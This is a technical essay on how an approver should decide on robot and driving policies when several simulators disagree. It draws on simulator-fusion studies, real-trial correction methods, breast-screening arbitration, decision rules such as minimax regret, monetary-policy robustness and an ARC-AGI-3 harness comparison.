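When the checks succeed independently of each other, the approver should start with the one that has the highest chance of settling the disagreement per hour, which is not always the shortest. Suppose one check takes 2 hours and settles 20 per cent of cases, and another takes 30 hours and settles 60 per cent. Starting with the short check takes 2 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 hours on average, and starting with the long one takes 30 + 0.4 × 2 = 30.8 hours. If the short check settled only 2 per cent of cases, starting with it would take 2 + 0.98 × 30 = 31.4 hours, so starting with the long one would be slightly faster.

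A tester can find where two simulated histories diverge by comparing the car's position in both simulators at each moment. Repeated runs show how much difference to expect from chance. If positions in one simulator vary by up to 10 centimetres between runs, the first larger gap between simulators is worth investigating. But small differences accumulate, so the gap may become visible well after the step that caused it. To avoid this, the tester can borrow MOReL's comparison and, at each step, put both simulators in the same state, apply the same action and compare only the next state. A large gap then points to that moment, such as when a wheel touches a wet kerb. This works only if the simulators allow the tester to set their full state.

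### Sending doubtful scenarios to a detailed simulator

Running every scenario in a detailed simulator can be too slow, so *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) predicts which scenarios need one. The study tested two automated driving systems, each in a fast simulator and a detailed one. For Autoware Mini, the fast simulator gave the system the true positions of obstacles, while in CARLA, the detailed one, the system had to detect them from simulated laser scans. For FrenetiX, the fast simulator was two-dimensional and the detailed one was BeamNG.

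The researchers first ran 592 scenarios in both simulators of a pair. The verdicts agreed on 78.5 per cent of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3 per cent for FrenetiX. These rates make the less detailed simulators look better than they are, since both simulators in a pair reported a failure in only 1.7 per cent of scenarios. The study's precision and recall figures imply that passing every scenario without simulating anything would have matched the detailed simulator's verdicts more often. Those figures also fit the stated agreement rates only if the two driving systems are swapped, so it is unclear which rate belongs to which system.

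The researchers then trained a classifier to predict agreement from a scenario's settings, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance. When searching for failures, SimFusion ran a scenario in the faster simulator if the predicted probability of agreement was above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise. MultiSim, the earlier search method, could skip scenarios where disagreement was predicted, whereas SimFusion runs them in the detailed simulator.

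In the same search time, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many failures confirmed by the detailed simulator as a search using that simulator alone. It also needed 31 per cent fewer detailed runs (3,085 compared with 4,500). Much of the gain seems to come from simply having a fast simulator. For FrenetiX, SimFusion found 2.7 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, but only 22 per cent more than a version that chose between the simulators at random. These figures imply that the random version found about 2.2 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone.

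For approval, the number of failures missed matters more than the number found. Sorokin and colleagues sampled scenarios that had passed in the less detailed simulator and had never been run in the detailed one, then ran them in the detailed one. There, 20 per cent failed in the emergency-braking test and 16 per cent failed for FrenetiX. This check treats the detailed simulator as correct, so it cannot reveal a failure that occurs only on a real road.

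### Pairing real trials with simulated ones

Real trials can settle what no simulator can, but approvers can afford few of them. SureSim, a method from Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, makes each one go further. The tester draws n + N test situations at random, simulates the policy in all of them and runs real trials in n of them. If f_i is the simulated score in situation i and y_i is the real one, then

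estimate = average of f_i over all n + N situations + average of (y_i − f_i) over the n paired ones.

Suppose a robot that picks up objects has an average score of 70 per cent over all 760 objects in simulation. For the 60 objects that it also handles in reality, it averages 65 per cent in simulation and 55 per cent in reality. The correction is −10 points, so its estimated real average over all 760 objects is 60 per cent. This is higher than the measured 55 per cent because the 60 objects were harder than usual, as their lower simulated average shows.

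SureSim also returns a confidence interval, a range that contains the policy's true average score with at least a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. This guarantee holds even with few trials and a biased simulator, though a poor simulator makes the range wider. The number of real trials limits how narrow the range can become, because extra simulations provide no more information about the difference between simulation and reality.

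The method helps when y_i − f_i varies less than y_i does. If the real and simulated scores have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, then

Var(y_i − f_i) = 2σ²(1 − ρ),

which is below σ² only if ρ is above 0.5. The experiments fit this pattern. For a policy trained to pick up a tomato and tested on other objects, the correlation was 0.72. With 60 real objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the 90 per cent interval narrowed from 18.7 to 16 points. SureSim saved more than a quarter of the hardware trials that real testing alone would have needed to reach the same width. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was over 20 per cent. When the correlation was about −0.05, the simulations brought no benefit.

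An approver can use the interval to choose among the same three outcomes: approve if the whole interval is above the criterion, reject if it is all below, and otherwise run more trials. With an estimate of 59 per cent and a criterion of 50, an interval 16 points wide runs from 51 to 67 and supports approval. If the interval were 18.7 points wide, it would start just below 50, and the approver would run more trials. The approver should fix the number of trials in advance, because adding trials until the interval clears the criterion increases the chance of error.

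The guarantee assumes that the test situations are drawn at random from the situations the policy will meet in use. Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet this assumption because they had no large collection of real objects with matching digital models. They took most of the additional simulated objects from a separate library and removed those unlike anything in the real set. An average score is also a poor guide to rare accidents. After 60 real trials without a collision, the true collision rate could still be almost 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

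### Two radiologists and an arbiter

Breast screening tests escalation on a large scale. Two readers examine each X-ray, and either can flag it as suspicious, much as a simulator can fail a policy. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the European standard is that a third reader, the arbiter, decides when the two disagree. A missed cancer corresponds to a false approval and a needless recall to a false rejection, although a recall leads to more tests rather than a final verdict.

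*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women at 33 English centres. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76 per cent of them. Recalling every woman flagged by either reader would have raised this to 6.19 per cent, but arbitration reduced it to 4.08 per cent. Of the 7,055 cancers detected, 627 (8.9 per cent) had been flagged only by the second reader. Double reading with arbitration therefore found more cancers than the first reader alone would have, while recalling fewer women.

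The number of cancers that arbitration missed is harder to establish. In the English study, arbitration cleared almost 17,000 women whom at least one reader had flagged, and any cancers missed among them would not appear in the total of detected cancers. Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004) warn in *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands* that a panel may not catch every disputed abnormality that later proves malignant.

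A later Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), compared several rules on 106,093 X-rays. It followed the women for two years to measure missed cancers. Radiographers, the staff who take the X-rays, provided the additional readings. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that the screening found.

| Rule | Women referred | Cancers found per 1,000 | Sensitivity |
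|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1.24% | 4.64 | 63.9% |
| Two radiologists, who discuss disagreements | 1.36% | 4.98 | 68.6% |
| Two radiologists, refer if either flags | 1.39% | 5.00 | 68.8% |
| Two radiologists and two radiographers, refer if anyone flags | 2.04% | 5.58 | 76.9% |

Discussion avoided only 25 referrals and missed two cancers that the stricter rule would have found. The difference is small partly because the second radiologist could see the first one's opinion, which left fewer disagreements to discuss. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports that second readers who know the first decision appear to copy some recalls, so those cases bypass arbitration. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 X-rays, second readers did not know the first decision. Referring every woman flagged by either reader found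 82 more cancers than using one reader and caused 530 more false alarms. Simulator teams should likewise submit their verdicts before they see anyone else's.

*Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reports on 815 disagreements between readers at one screening unit over two years. The unit recalled 312 of the women and found 40 cancers, about one for every 20 disagreements. Disagreement was a useful signal even though most disputed cases were harmless.

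An arbiter helps most if it provides better evidence. A third simulator of the same quality that breaks ties between two others only reproduces a majority vote. A human arbiter who can examine both readings, a detailed simulator, or a real trial may do better.

### Auditing unanimous decisions

If every simulator makes the same error, there will be no disagreement to trigger an investigation. Even when any one of four readings was enough for a referral, the Dutch screening missed 23 per cent of known cancers. Some of these probably developed after the X-ray, but all the readers may have missed others that were visible.

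Shared errors also make simulators disagree less often, so an approver who watched only the rate of disagreement would mistakenly think that the simulators had improved. Under the common-verdict model from the previous section, the number of investigations per 1,000 policies falls from 360 to 252, while the number of unacceptable policies with three passes rises from 0.2 to about six.

The remedy is to investigate a random sample of unanimously passed policies. In this model, about 554 policies receive three passes. An audit of one in ten has roughly a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of the six bad ones, so finding none in a single year would be weak reassurance. It takes about 270 clean audits to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1.1 per cent of unanimous approvals are wrong. The audits have to use evidence from outside the panel, preferably real trials, because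 rerunning the same simulators would repeat their shared error.

An approver can audit unfamiliar policies more often without distorting the estimate of total errors, as long as every policy has a known chance of selection. If the approver audits half of the unfamiliar policies and one in 20 of the familiar ones, each error found in an unfamiliar policy counts as two and each error found in a familiar one counts as 20. Auditing only policies that look suspicious may find more errors, but it gives no estimate of how many remain.

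Unanimous rejections need audits too. With the common verdict, about 38 of the 194 policies that fail in all three simulators, or one in five, are acceptable. Breast screening has little evidence on the equivalent case, in which both readers flag an X-ray. A guideline document from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes a lack of published articles on discussing such X-rays. One British unit does discuss them at a weekly meeting. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues report in *Arbitration/consensus meeting, is it worth it?* that the meeting reviewed 395 agreed and disputed cases and decided that 183 needed no recall, but they do not give separate figures for the agreed cases.

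### Adjudicators, deadlines and interim use

The adjudicator who closes an investigation should not work for the developer or for a team whose simulator is in dispute, since both have a stake in the answer. The simulator teams still need to take part because they know their software best. The adjudicator can ask them to explain the first step at which the simulators diverge before telling them which explanation would lead to approval. Writing down the reason for each decision would also let auditors check later whether the adjudicator tends to favour one simulator.

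Investigations need a deadline and a default decision that applies if they miss it. If the default is approval, the developer gains by delaying the release of logs. If the default is rejection, an approver with too few staff can reject policies just by leaving them in the queue. With the losses used above, rejection is clearly the best default for a policy with one pass. For a policy with two passes, the expected loss is 0.81 for approval and 0.98 for rejection. These figures are close enough that a modest risk of developers deliberately delaying would make rejection the better default, with the right to resubmit once the missing evidence arrives.

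The existing policy, if there is one, can stay in use during the investigation. If the new policy is better, a slow investigation can do harm beyond what it costs to run, because it delays the improvement. The approver could also allow the new policy to run only in conditions where all the simulators passed it, such as dry roads at low speed, with a human or the old policy taking over elsewhere. This limits the harm from the disputed behaviour, but the new policy may still fail in the permitted conditions if the simulators share an error. Restricted use also cannot replace the trials that the investigation called for, because months of safe driving on dry roads will not settle a disagreement about wet ones.

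## Setting the rule by the cost of each error

Investigations take time and money, so an approver will still settle many cases on the panel's verdicts alone. Choosing a rule for those cases means comparing the harm from false approvals with the harm from false rejections. Let u be the share of submitted policies that are unacceptable, and let c_1 and c_2 again be the costs of a false approval and a false rejection. The expected loss per submitted policy is

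u × c_1 × P(approve | unacceptable) + (1 − u) × c_2 × P(reject | acceptable).

Dividing by (1 − u) × c_2 does not change which rule comes out best, and it leaves

loss = L × false approval rate + false rejection rate,

where L is the loss ratio. The next table puts the error rates of the original running example, with independent errors, into this formula.

| Rule | L = 0.1 | L = 1 | L = 10 | L = 50 |
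|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three passes | 0.03 | 0.27 | 2.71 | 13.55 |
| Two of three pass | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 1.46 |
| All three pass | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Approving a policy that passes in any one simulator is best at a ratio of 0.1, a majority vote is best at 1 and 10, and the worst-case rule is best at 50. Rejecting every policy without running a simulator would give a loss of 1 at any ratio, which is better than a majority vote once the ratio exceeds about 34.

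The worst-case rule and a majority vote differ only on policies that pass in exactly two simulators. The worst-case rule is therefore better if

L > P(exactly two pass | acceptable) / P(exactly two pass | unacceptable) = 0.325 / 0.027 ≈ 12.

The same calculation for policies that pass in exactly one simulator shows that majority voting beats the any-one-passes rule when the ratio is above about 0.24. Majority voting is therefore the best of the three rules over a fifty-fold range of ratios, and an approver whose ratio is well inside that range does not need to know its exact value.

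Under the common-verdict model, in which the simulators return a shared verdict on 30 per cent of policies, the break-even point is still 12, because the likelihood ratio of two passes and a fail does not change. But split verdicts are 30 per cent rarer, so the choice of rule matters less. When a wrong approval is 50 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the worst-case rule's advantage over a majority vote falls from 1.02 to 0.72. When the two errors are equally bad, the majority vote's advantage falls from 0.30 to 0.21.

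Other kinds of dependence move the break-even point. If the simulators share a verdict on 60 per cent of unacceptable policies but only 30 per cent of acceptable ones, the break-even point rises to 21. In the earlier example, where a tenth of unacceptable policies were hard for every team, it falls to about 7, provided that wrong fails remain independent. An approver who knows only that simulators share errors therefore cannot tell whether to be stricter.

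### What goes into the ratio

Suppose an unacceptable delivery-robot policy does £50,000 of damage a week and the operator notices after four weeks, so a false approval costs £200,000. A false rejection also costs £200,000, because £20,000 of benefits are lost each week for the ten weeks until the developer wins approval. The two costs are equal, so if 200 of every 1,000 policies are unacceptable, the loss ratio is 1 × 200/800 = 0.25. At that ratio, a majority vote is only just better than approving any policy that passes in at least one simulator.

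If the damage instead goes unnoticed for two years, a false approval costs £5.2 million and the ratio rises to 6.5. If half of all submitted policies are also unacceptable, the ratio rises to 26 and the worst-case rule is best. The simulators are equally accurate in all three cases, so the best rule changes because of how long the harm continues and how many bad policies developers submit.

An approver needs to estimate both sides of the ratio, which are the harm from approving a bad policy and the harm from keeping a sound one out of use. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the example of a doctor choosing between monitoring a patient at risk of illness and treating the patient aggressively. Treatment may prevent the illness, but monitoring avoids side effects, and the doctor cannot choose well without knowing how large each effect is.

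Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Manski argues that decision-makers cannot avoid value judgments when scientific uncertainty limits what they can predict, and cites the economist Paul Samuelson's view that society, not the economist, should supply the values. On that view, simulator teams should report error rates and let whoever is accountable to the people affected decide how serious each error is.

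### A cap on false approvals

People who cannot agree on a loss ratio may still agree on a limit, such as approving at most 5 per cent of unacceptable policies. A 1933 result by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson gives a rule that rejects as few acceptable policies as possible within that limit. The rule is to approve policies in order, starting with those whose verdicts have the highest likelihood ratios, until the false approval rate reaches the limit.

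With a cap of 5 per cent, a majority vote qualifies at 2.8 per cent. With a cap of 1 per cent, only the worst-case rule does, and false rejections jump from 6 to 39 per cent. The approver could use up the rest of the 1 per cent by also approving a random third of the policies with two passes:

false approvals = 0.001 + 0.027 / 3 = 0.010,

false rejections = 0.386 − 0.325 / 3 ≈ 0.278.

Few developers would accept a lottery, but the calculation shows how many acceptable policies the approver rejects because three verdicts allow so few distinct rules. Combining the simulators' scores instead of their verdicts would allow finer adjustments.

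A cap still implies a view about how the losses from the two errors compare. An approver who sets it at 1 per cent and uses the worst-case rule is acting as if the loss ratio were above 12. The cap limits the share of unacceptable policies that are approved, so the number approved still depends on how many are unacceptable. A majority vote falsely approves 5.6 policies in every 1,000 if 200 are unacceptable, and 14 if 500 are. The approver can only be confident of meeting the cap if the error rates are right. Under the common-verdict model, even the worst-case rule approves 3.1 per cent of unacceptable policies.

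### Minimax regret

Regret is the difference between the result of a decision and the best result available. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) contrasts this with maximin, which doesn't take into account what else was achievable in the same circumstances.

Suppose an existing policy is known to succeed 50 per cent of the time, and the approver requires a new one to do at least as well. The approver treats each simulator as one possible account of the real world.

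| | Success rate of new policy | Regret from keeping the old policy | Regret from approving the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Simulator B | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Simulator C | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| Largest regret | | 30 | 5 |

The worst-case rule rejects the new policy because it fails in C. Minimax regret approves it, because the approver would lose at most 5 points by approving and could lose 30 by refusing.

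When the old policy's score is known, this rule approves the new policy if the midpoint between its lowest and highest scores is above the old policy's score. Here the midpoint is 62.5. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) derives a similar result for a planner who knows how well off people are now and what share of them prefer a proposed change, but not how strongly. Under maximin, the planner keeps the status quo whatever share prefers the change. A planner using minimax regret adopts the change if that share exceeds average welfare under the status quo, on a scale from 0 to 1, so support from 41 per cent is enough when the average is 0.4.

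The midpoint gives an optimistic simulator as much influence as the worst-case rule gives a pessimistic one. With scores of 45, 48 and 60, the midpoint is 52.5 and the policy is approved, although two of the three simulators predict that it will do worse than the old one, which scores 50. The approver must still compare harms to use this method. If each point below 50 were ten times as harmful as each point above it was beneficial, the largest regret would be 50 from approving the new policy and 10 from keeping the old one, so the approver would keep the old one.

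What minimax regret avoids is the need to know how common unacceptable policies are. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) calculates the regret of a decision rule as the probability of an error multiplied by the welfare it loses. If a false approval is five times as bad as a false rejection, the largest regrets in the running example are

any one passes: 5 × 0.271 ≈ 1.36,

two of three pass: 5 × 0.028 = 0.14,

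all three pass: 0.386.

The majority vote is the best of the three rules, and it remains so until a false approval is almost 14 times as bad as a false rejection. Maximin would instead reject every policy, since any rule that sometimes approves policies might approve a harmful one. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds that maximin typically leads to such "no-data rules", which keep the status quo whatever the evidence, and traces this criticism of maximin to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951. The worst-case rule is less extreme because it approves a policy that passes in every simulator, even though they might all be wrong.

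### Repeated submissions

All these error rates are for a single submission. Suppose a developer may resubmit an unacceptable policy after each rejection, and the simulators make fresh, independent errors every time. Over ten attempts, the chance that a majority vote approves it at least once is

1 − 0.972¹⁰ ≈ 0.25.

The chance that a faulty policy is approved at least once in ten attempts is about 1 per cent under the worst-case rule and 96 per cent under the any-one-passes rule. These figures assume that the simulators make fresh errors on every attempt, which is the least favourable assumption. If the policy is unchanged and the errors come from the simulators' physics, the tenth verdict will mostly repeat the first. The risk is greater when verdicts vary between runs or the developer makes small changes that alter the errors without fixing the fault.

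Resubmitted policies are also more likely to be unacceptable than new ones. Of 1,000 new policies, a majority vote rejects about 194 unacceptable and 49 acceptable ones. If all of these are resubmitted unchanged, the odds that a policy is unacceptable rise from 1:4 to 4:1, which multiplies the loss ratio by 16. An approver whose loss ratio is 1 for first attempts is right to use a majority vote for them, but the ratio is 16 for second attempts, so the approver should then require all three simulators to pass the policy.

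Better still, the approver can keep the earlier verdicts. Suppose a policy gets one pass and two fails on each of its first two attempts, then two passes and a fail on the third. The third result alone has a likelihood ratio of 12, enough for approval at a loss ratio of 1. The whole record has a ratio of

0.236 × 0.236 × 12 ≈ 0.67,

which is not enough. If the developer has really repaired the policy, the old verdicts concern a different policy and should count for less, so the approver needs to see what changed.

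Allowing repeated attempts can be useful when the rule is strict. Three attempts under the worst-case rule would approve 0.3 per cent of unacceptable policies and reject 5.7 per cent of acceptable ones, both slightly lower than with one majority vote. This again requires the simulators' errors to be independent between attempts, and it takes up to nine simulator tests instead of three.

### Interest-rate rules tested in rival economic models

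Central banks face a comparable choice when economists disagree about how the economy works. Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, tested simple rules for setting interest rates in three models of the United States economy. Each rule has the form

interest rate = ρ × last quarter's rate + (1 − ρ + α) × inflation + β × output gap,

where the output gap is the difference between actual and potential output. In one model, households and firms base their decisions on what they expect to happen. In another, inflation and output depend only on past values, and the third combines both. The researchers scored a rule in each model by adding up the variances of inflation, the output gap and changes in the interest rate, with different weights on the last two.

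A rule designed for one model could be disastrous in another. The best policy for the forward-looking model made the backward-looking economy unstable under every set of weights. Levin and Williams therefore searched for the values of ρ, α and β that gave the lowest average loss over the three models, and then for those that gave the lowest worst-case loss. The table shows the results with a weight of 1 on the output gap and 0.5 on interest-rate changes.

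| | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for each model | 9.6 | 19.5 | 11.3 | 13.5 |
| Rule with lowest average loss | 12.1 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 15.8 |
| Rule with lowest worst-case loss | 12.3 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 18.4 |

Minimising the worst case lowered the highest loss by only 4 per cent and raised the average by 17 per cent. The mixed model has a high loss even under its own best policy, so minimising the highest loss favoured that model at the expense of the backward-looking one. Levin and Williams call this sensitivity to each model's baseline loss problematic. Regret adjusts for the baseline because it is the difference between a policy's loss in a model and the best achievable loss in that model. The averaging rule's regret is at most 3.0 in any model, while the worst-case rule's is 10.2 in the backward-looking one.

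The pattern held for every set of weights that included output. The averaging rules had average losses 14 to 24 per cent above the best achievable, while the worst-case rules produced losses in the backward-looking model 74 to 116 per cent above its best. Levin and Williams suggest that 25 or even 50 per cent might be satisfactory and much more than 100 per cent unacceptable. In five other models not used in the search, the averaging rules had losses 3 to 68 per cent above the best. But when the weights ignored output, the averaging rules' losses were 57 to 75 per cent above the best, and no simple rule did well in all three models.

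Kuester and Wieland (2008; final version 2010) found a smaller gap between the two approaches in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, using four models developed at the European Central Bank. Compared with averaging, minimising the worst case cut the highest loss by 7 per cent and raised the average loss by 6 to 17 per cent, depending on the weight given to output. They consider this increase moderate for the protection gained, but still recommend against a pure worst-case approach.

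One reason is that the worst-case approach made the same choices as someone who put a probability of 96 to 100 per cent on a single model. Another is that small changes to the chosen rule could make it perform much worse in one of the other models. The approach also does not respond to new evidence about which model is right. By the end of 2005, data from the new currency area had raised the probability of one model from 25 to about 70 per cent and lowered that of the model behind the worst case to about 10 per cent. The worst-case choice stayed the same.

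Kuester and Wieland propose a compromise that minimises

(1 − e) × average loss + e × highest loss,

with e between 0 and 1. An approver can apply the same formula to scores, using the lowest one in place of the highest loss. The new policy with success rates of 80, 75 and 45 per cent has an average of 66.7. With e at 0.5, its combined score is 55.8, which meets the criterion of 50. It would fail if e were above 0.77.

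*Complexity and Monetary Policy*, a later comparison of eleven euro-area models, also found that rules tuned to one model were fragile and that averaging had merits. None of these studies shows which approach works better in a real economy, because they all measure losses in models. By design, averaging gives the lowest average loss and the worst-case approach gives the lowest maximum loss, so the useful finding is how much worse each does on the other measure. A central bank can adjust a rule until it performs tolerably in every model, whereas an approver usually has to accept or reject the policy the developer submits.

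### How strict to be

The case for strictness is strongest when harm cannot be undone, because an approver can reconsider a rejected policy next year but cannot reverse a death. Hill and colleagues report that the commission managing Southern Ocean fisheries aims to prevent ecosystem changes that could not be reversed within two or three decades. Under such an objective, slow recovery is itself a reason for caution.

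Small risks of irreversible harm also accumulate. Suppose developers submit 1,000 policies a year, 200 of them unacceptable, and one false approval in 100 leads to an irreversible disaster. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 43 per cent under a majority vote and 2 per cent under the worst-case rule. With the common verdict, the chances rise to 63 and 46 per cent.

Rejecting too many policies also harms people. If an existing driving policy injures ten people a month and its replacement would injure six, each month of wrongly refusing the replacement results in four avoidable injuries. These are as irreversible as injuries caused by a bad policy, but nobody can identify the four people who would have been spared. The argument for a strict approval rule therefore depends on what the new policy would replace. It is much stronger for a robot doing a task that people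 already do safely than for a driving policy replacing a more dangerous one.

A strict rule may also lead developers to avoid review, for instance by describing a new policy as a minor update or using it where no approval is required. In the running example, the worst-case rule prevents 5.4 false approvals per 1,000 policies compared with a majority vote. That benefit would disappear if the developers of just 2.7 per cent of the unacceptable policies skipped review in response. Compulsory review with penalties for evasion weakens this objection, but only if someone can detect unapproved use.

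The approver can apply different rules to different policies. If a tenth of policies could cause irreversible harm, the approver could use the worst-case rule for those and a majority vote for the rest. If both groups had the same share of unacceptable policies, this would reject about 75 acceptable policies per 1,000, compared with 309 if every policy had to pass in all three simulators. The approver would need to classify each policy before seeing its results, because developers would have a strong reason to argue that their policy belongs in the group decided by majority vote.

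## Comparing developers whose policies faced different simulators

Developers can face the same approval rule on different panels. Under the worst-case rule, an acceptable policy passes a panel of three of the running example's simulators 61 per cent of the time, but a panel of five only 44 per cent. A customer who compared two developers' approval rates would therefore prefer the one with the smaller panel, even if their policies were equally good. If each developer submits one acceptable policy and only one of them passes, it will be the one on the smaller panel two times out of three:

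P(only the three-simulator panel approves) = 0.614 × 0.556 ≈ 0.34,

P(only the five-simulator panel approves) = 0.386 × 0.444 ≈ 0.17.

Approvals from panels of the same size can also differ in reliability. Suppose another three simulators each wrongly pass 30 per cent of unacceptable policies and wrongly fail 5 per cent of acceptable ones. Out of 1,000 policies, 200 of them unacceptable, this panel approves 686 acceptable policies and 5.4 unacceptable ones, while the original panel approves 491 and 0.2. About 1 in 130 of the more lenient panel's approvals is wrong, compared with about 1 in 2,500 of the original panel's, but a developer using either panel can advertise that its policy passed all three simulators.

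### Simulator shopping

A developer who may choose the panel has a reason to choose a lenient one. Suppose ten simulators are available, all with the running example's error rates and independent errors, and the approver asks for passes in three. The developer runs an unacceptable policy in all ten and submits three passes if there are that many. The chance of finding them is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ − 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.07,

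compared with 0.001 for three simulators fixed in advance. The approver believes that the rule is unanimity, but in practice it is 3-of-10.

An approver can stop this by making developers name their panel before they run the policy. Developers could still choose simulators with a reputation for leniency, such as world models that tend to generate successes. A company that sells simulators may also lose customers if its product is stricter than its rivals', so simulators could become more lenient without any developer asking for it.

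Developers also have legitimate reasons to choose a simulator. A car that relies on laser scanners needs one that models them well. In the lane-keeping work, a developer who dropped Udacity because Dave-2 failed there on three-curve roads would have been choosing a simulator to get a pass, but would also have picked the one that agreed with the digital twin. An approver without a digital twin could not have told whether the choice was justified.

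### What a common simulator cancels

Running both policies in one simulator removes part of the problem. Earlier, we divided a score into the real success rate r, the simulator's average error b and a remaining error d. If policy X runs in simulator 1 and policy Y in simulator 2, then

s_1(X) − s_2(Y) = [r(X) − r(Y)] + [b_1 − b_2] + [d_1(X) − d_2(Y)].

When both policies run in the same simulator, the middle bracket is zero. In the earlier table, X was 10 points better than Y in reality and in both simulators. But comparing X's score of 55 in B with Y's score of 75 in A puts Y 20 points ahead. If simulators' average errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, and there are no other errors, a policy that is really 10 points better will look worse 24 per cent of the time when the two policies run in different simulators.

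In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) work out when this cancellation happens in a world model. The model's error at each step includes any mistake about the immediate reward and the effect of a wrongly predicted next state on later rewards. The error in a policy's total score is the average of these step errors over the situations the policy meets, divided by 1 − γ, where γ is again the discount on later rewards. The error in a comparison is the difference between the two policies' total-score errors. If the step error is the same everywhere, it cancels completely, however large it is.

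Usually it varies, so Ariq and Ahmad split it into a common pattern c and what is left over for each policy. They show that

error in the comparison ≤ (ε_1 + ε_2 + span(c) × TV) / (1 − γ).

Here ε_1 and ε_2 are the largest departures from the common pattern for each policy, and span(c) is the gap between the largest and smallest common error. TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the two policies differ in the situations they meet and the actions they take. Suppose γ is 0.9, the common error lies between 0.1 and 0.5 per step, and each policy departs from it by at most 0.01. Each total score could then be wrong by as much as 5.1. The estimated difference between the two scores is wrong by at most 0.6 if TV is 0.1, and by at most 2.2 if TV is 0.5. Two cautious driving policies are therefore easier to compare in a flawed simulator than a cautious policy and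 an aggressive one.

Ariq and Ahmad tested this on two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a walking figure, with a physics simulator standing in for the real world. For each body, they had 45 policies from three training methods and a world model trained on 500,000 recorded steps. They compared the world model's ranking of the policies with the physics simulator's using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Tau was 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker. Ignoring ties, this means the world models reversed about 19 of the 990 pairs for the cheetah and about 99 for the walker.

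The predicted scores themselves were less reliable. For the walker, the highest real score was 171.0, but the world model's highest predicted score was 136.5. If approval had required a predicted score of 150, all 45 policies would have been rejected, including at least one whose real score was above 150.

The researchers expected errors to cancel best between closely related policies, and for the walker they did. The world model put 4.4 per cent of pairs from the same training run in the wrong order, and 19.1 per cent of pairs from runs with different random seeds. For the cheetah, errors cancelled slightly less well within a run than between runs. Two companies' policies will usually have less in common than any of these pairs, so the ranking figures of 0.962 and 0.800 may be too optimistic for comparisons between developers.

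### Checking a ranking with real trials

Real trials can show whether the common simulator ranks two policies correctly, but Ariq and Ahmad found them less informative than they had hoped. They started both policies in each pair from the same conditions, in both the world model and the physics simulator. A few trials would have been enough to measure the difference between the policies if the world model's errors on them had been strongly correlated. The average correlations were only 0.007 and 0.090, apparently because the policies soon took different paths and ran into different errors. With 64 real runs, the largest budget, the procedure could certify 13.2 per cent of its decisions for the cheetah and none for the walker.

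The difficulty arose partly because the procedure was statistically cautious. Its confidence intervals contained the true difference more than 99.7 per cent of the time, when the study required only 93 per cent. A less conservative method might certify more, but it still could not use the correlation. For the walker, a method that ignored the world model and used all 64 runs to eliminate weak policies chose better ones on average, although the world model helped when fewer runs were available.

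Picking a winner is also harder than ranking pairs. When Ariq and Ahmad used the world model to choose the best walker from 32 candidates instead of eight, the average shortfall of its choice rose from 4.7 to 8.3 per cent on their normalised scale. With more candidates, it is more likely that one will come first because of an error in its favour. For the cheetah, the shortfall was tiny with eight candidates and even smaller with 32.

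Rankings became less reliable after the researchers trained ten policies per body further inside the fixed world model, as developers usually have an incentive to do. Average real scores fell by 22.4 and 28.5, while predicted scores fell by only 4.6 and 17.5. One cheetah policy lost more than half of its real score while its predicted score rose slightly. The world model's predictions understated the decline, but the policies did not learn to collect inflated scores, which is the more familiar worry. A common simulator can therefore become unreliable for ranking developers if they train against it.

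### One AI model, two harnesses

AI companies have recently had a public dispute over test conditions, though it concerns harnesses rather than simulators. A harness is the software that connects an AI model to a test and determines, among other things, what the model can remember between moves. The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the model has to work out for itself.

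ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the non-profit's September 2026 results for the model in two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. The second harness used OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. Astra's best score there was 99.9 per cent, and it scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

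*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article in The Next Web, reports that the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, which was used for Sol's score, Astra's gain was 55 points, not 92. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on the day of the launch, but The Next Web had still made the mismatched comparison in its own coverage.

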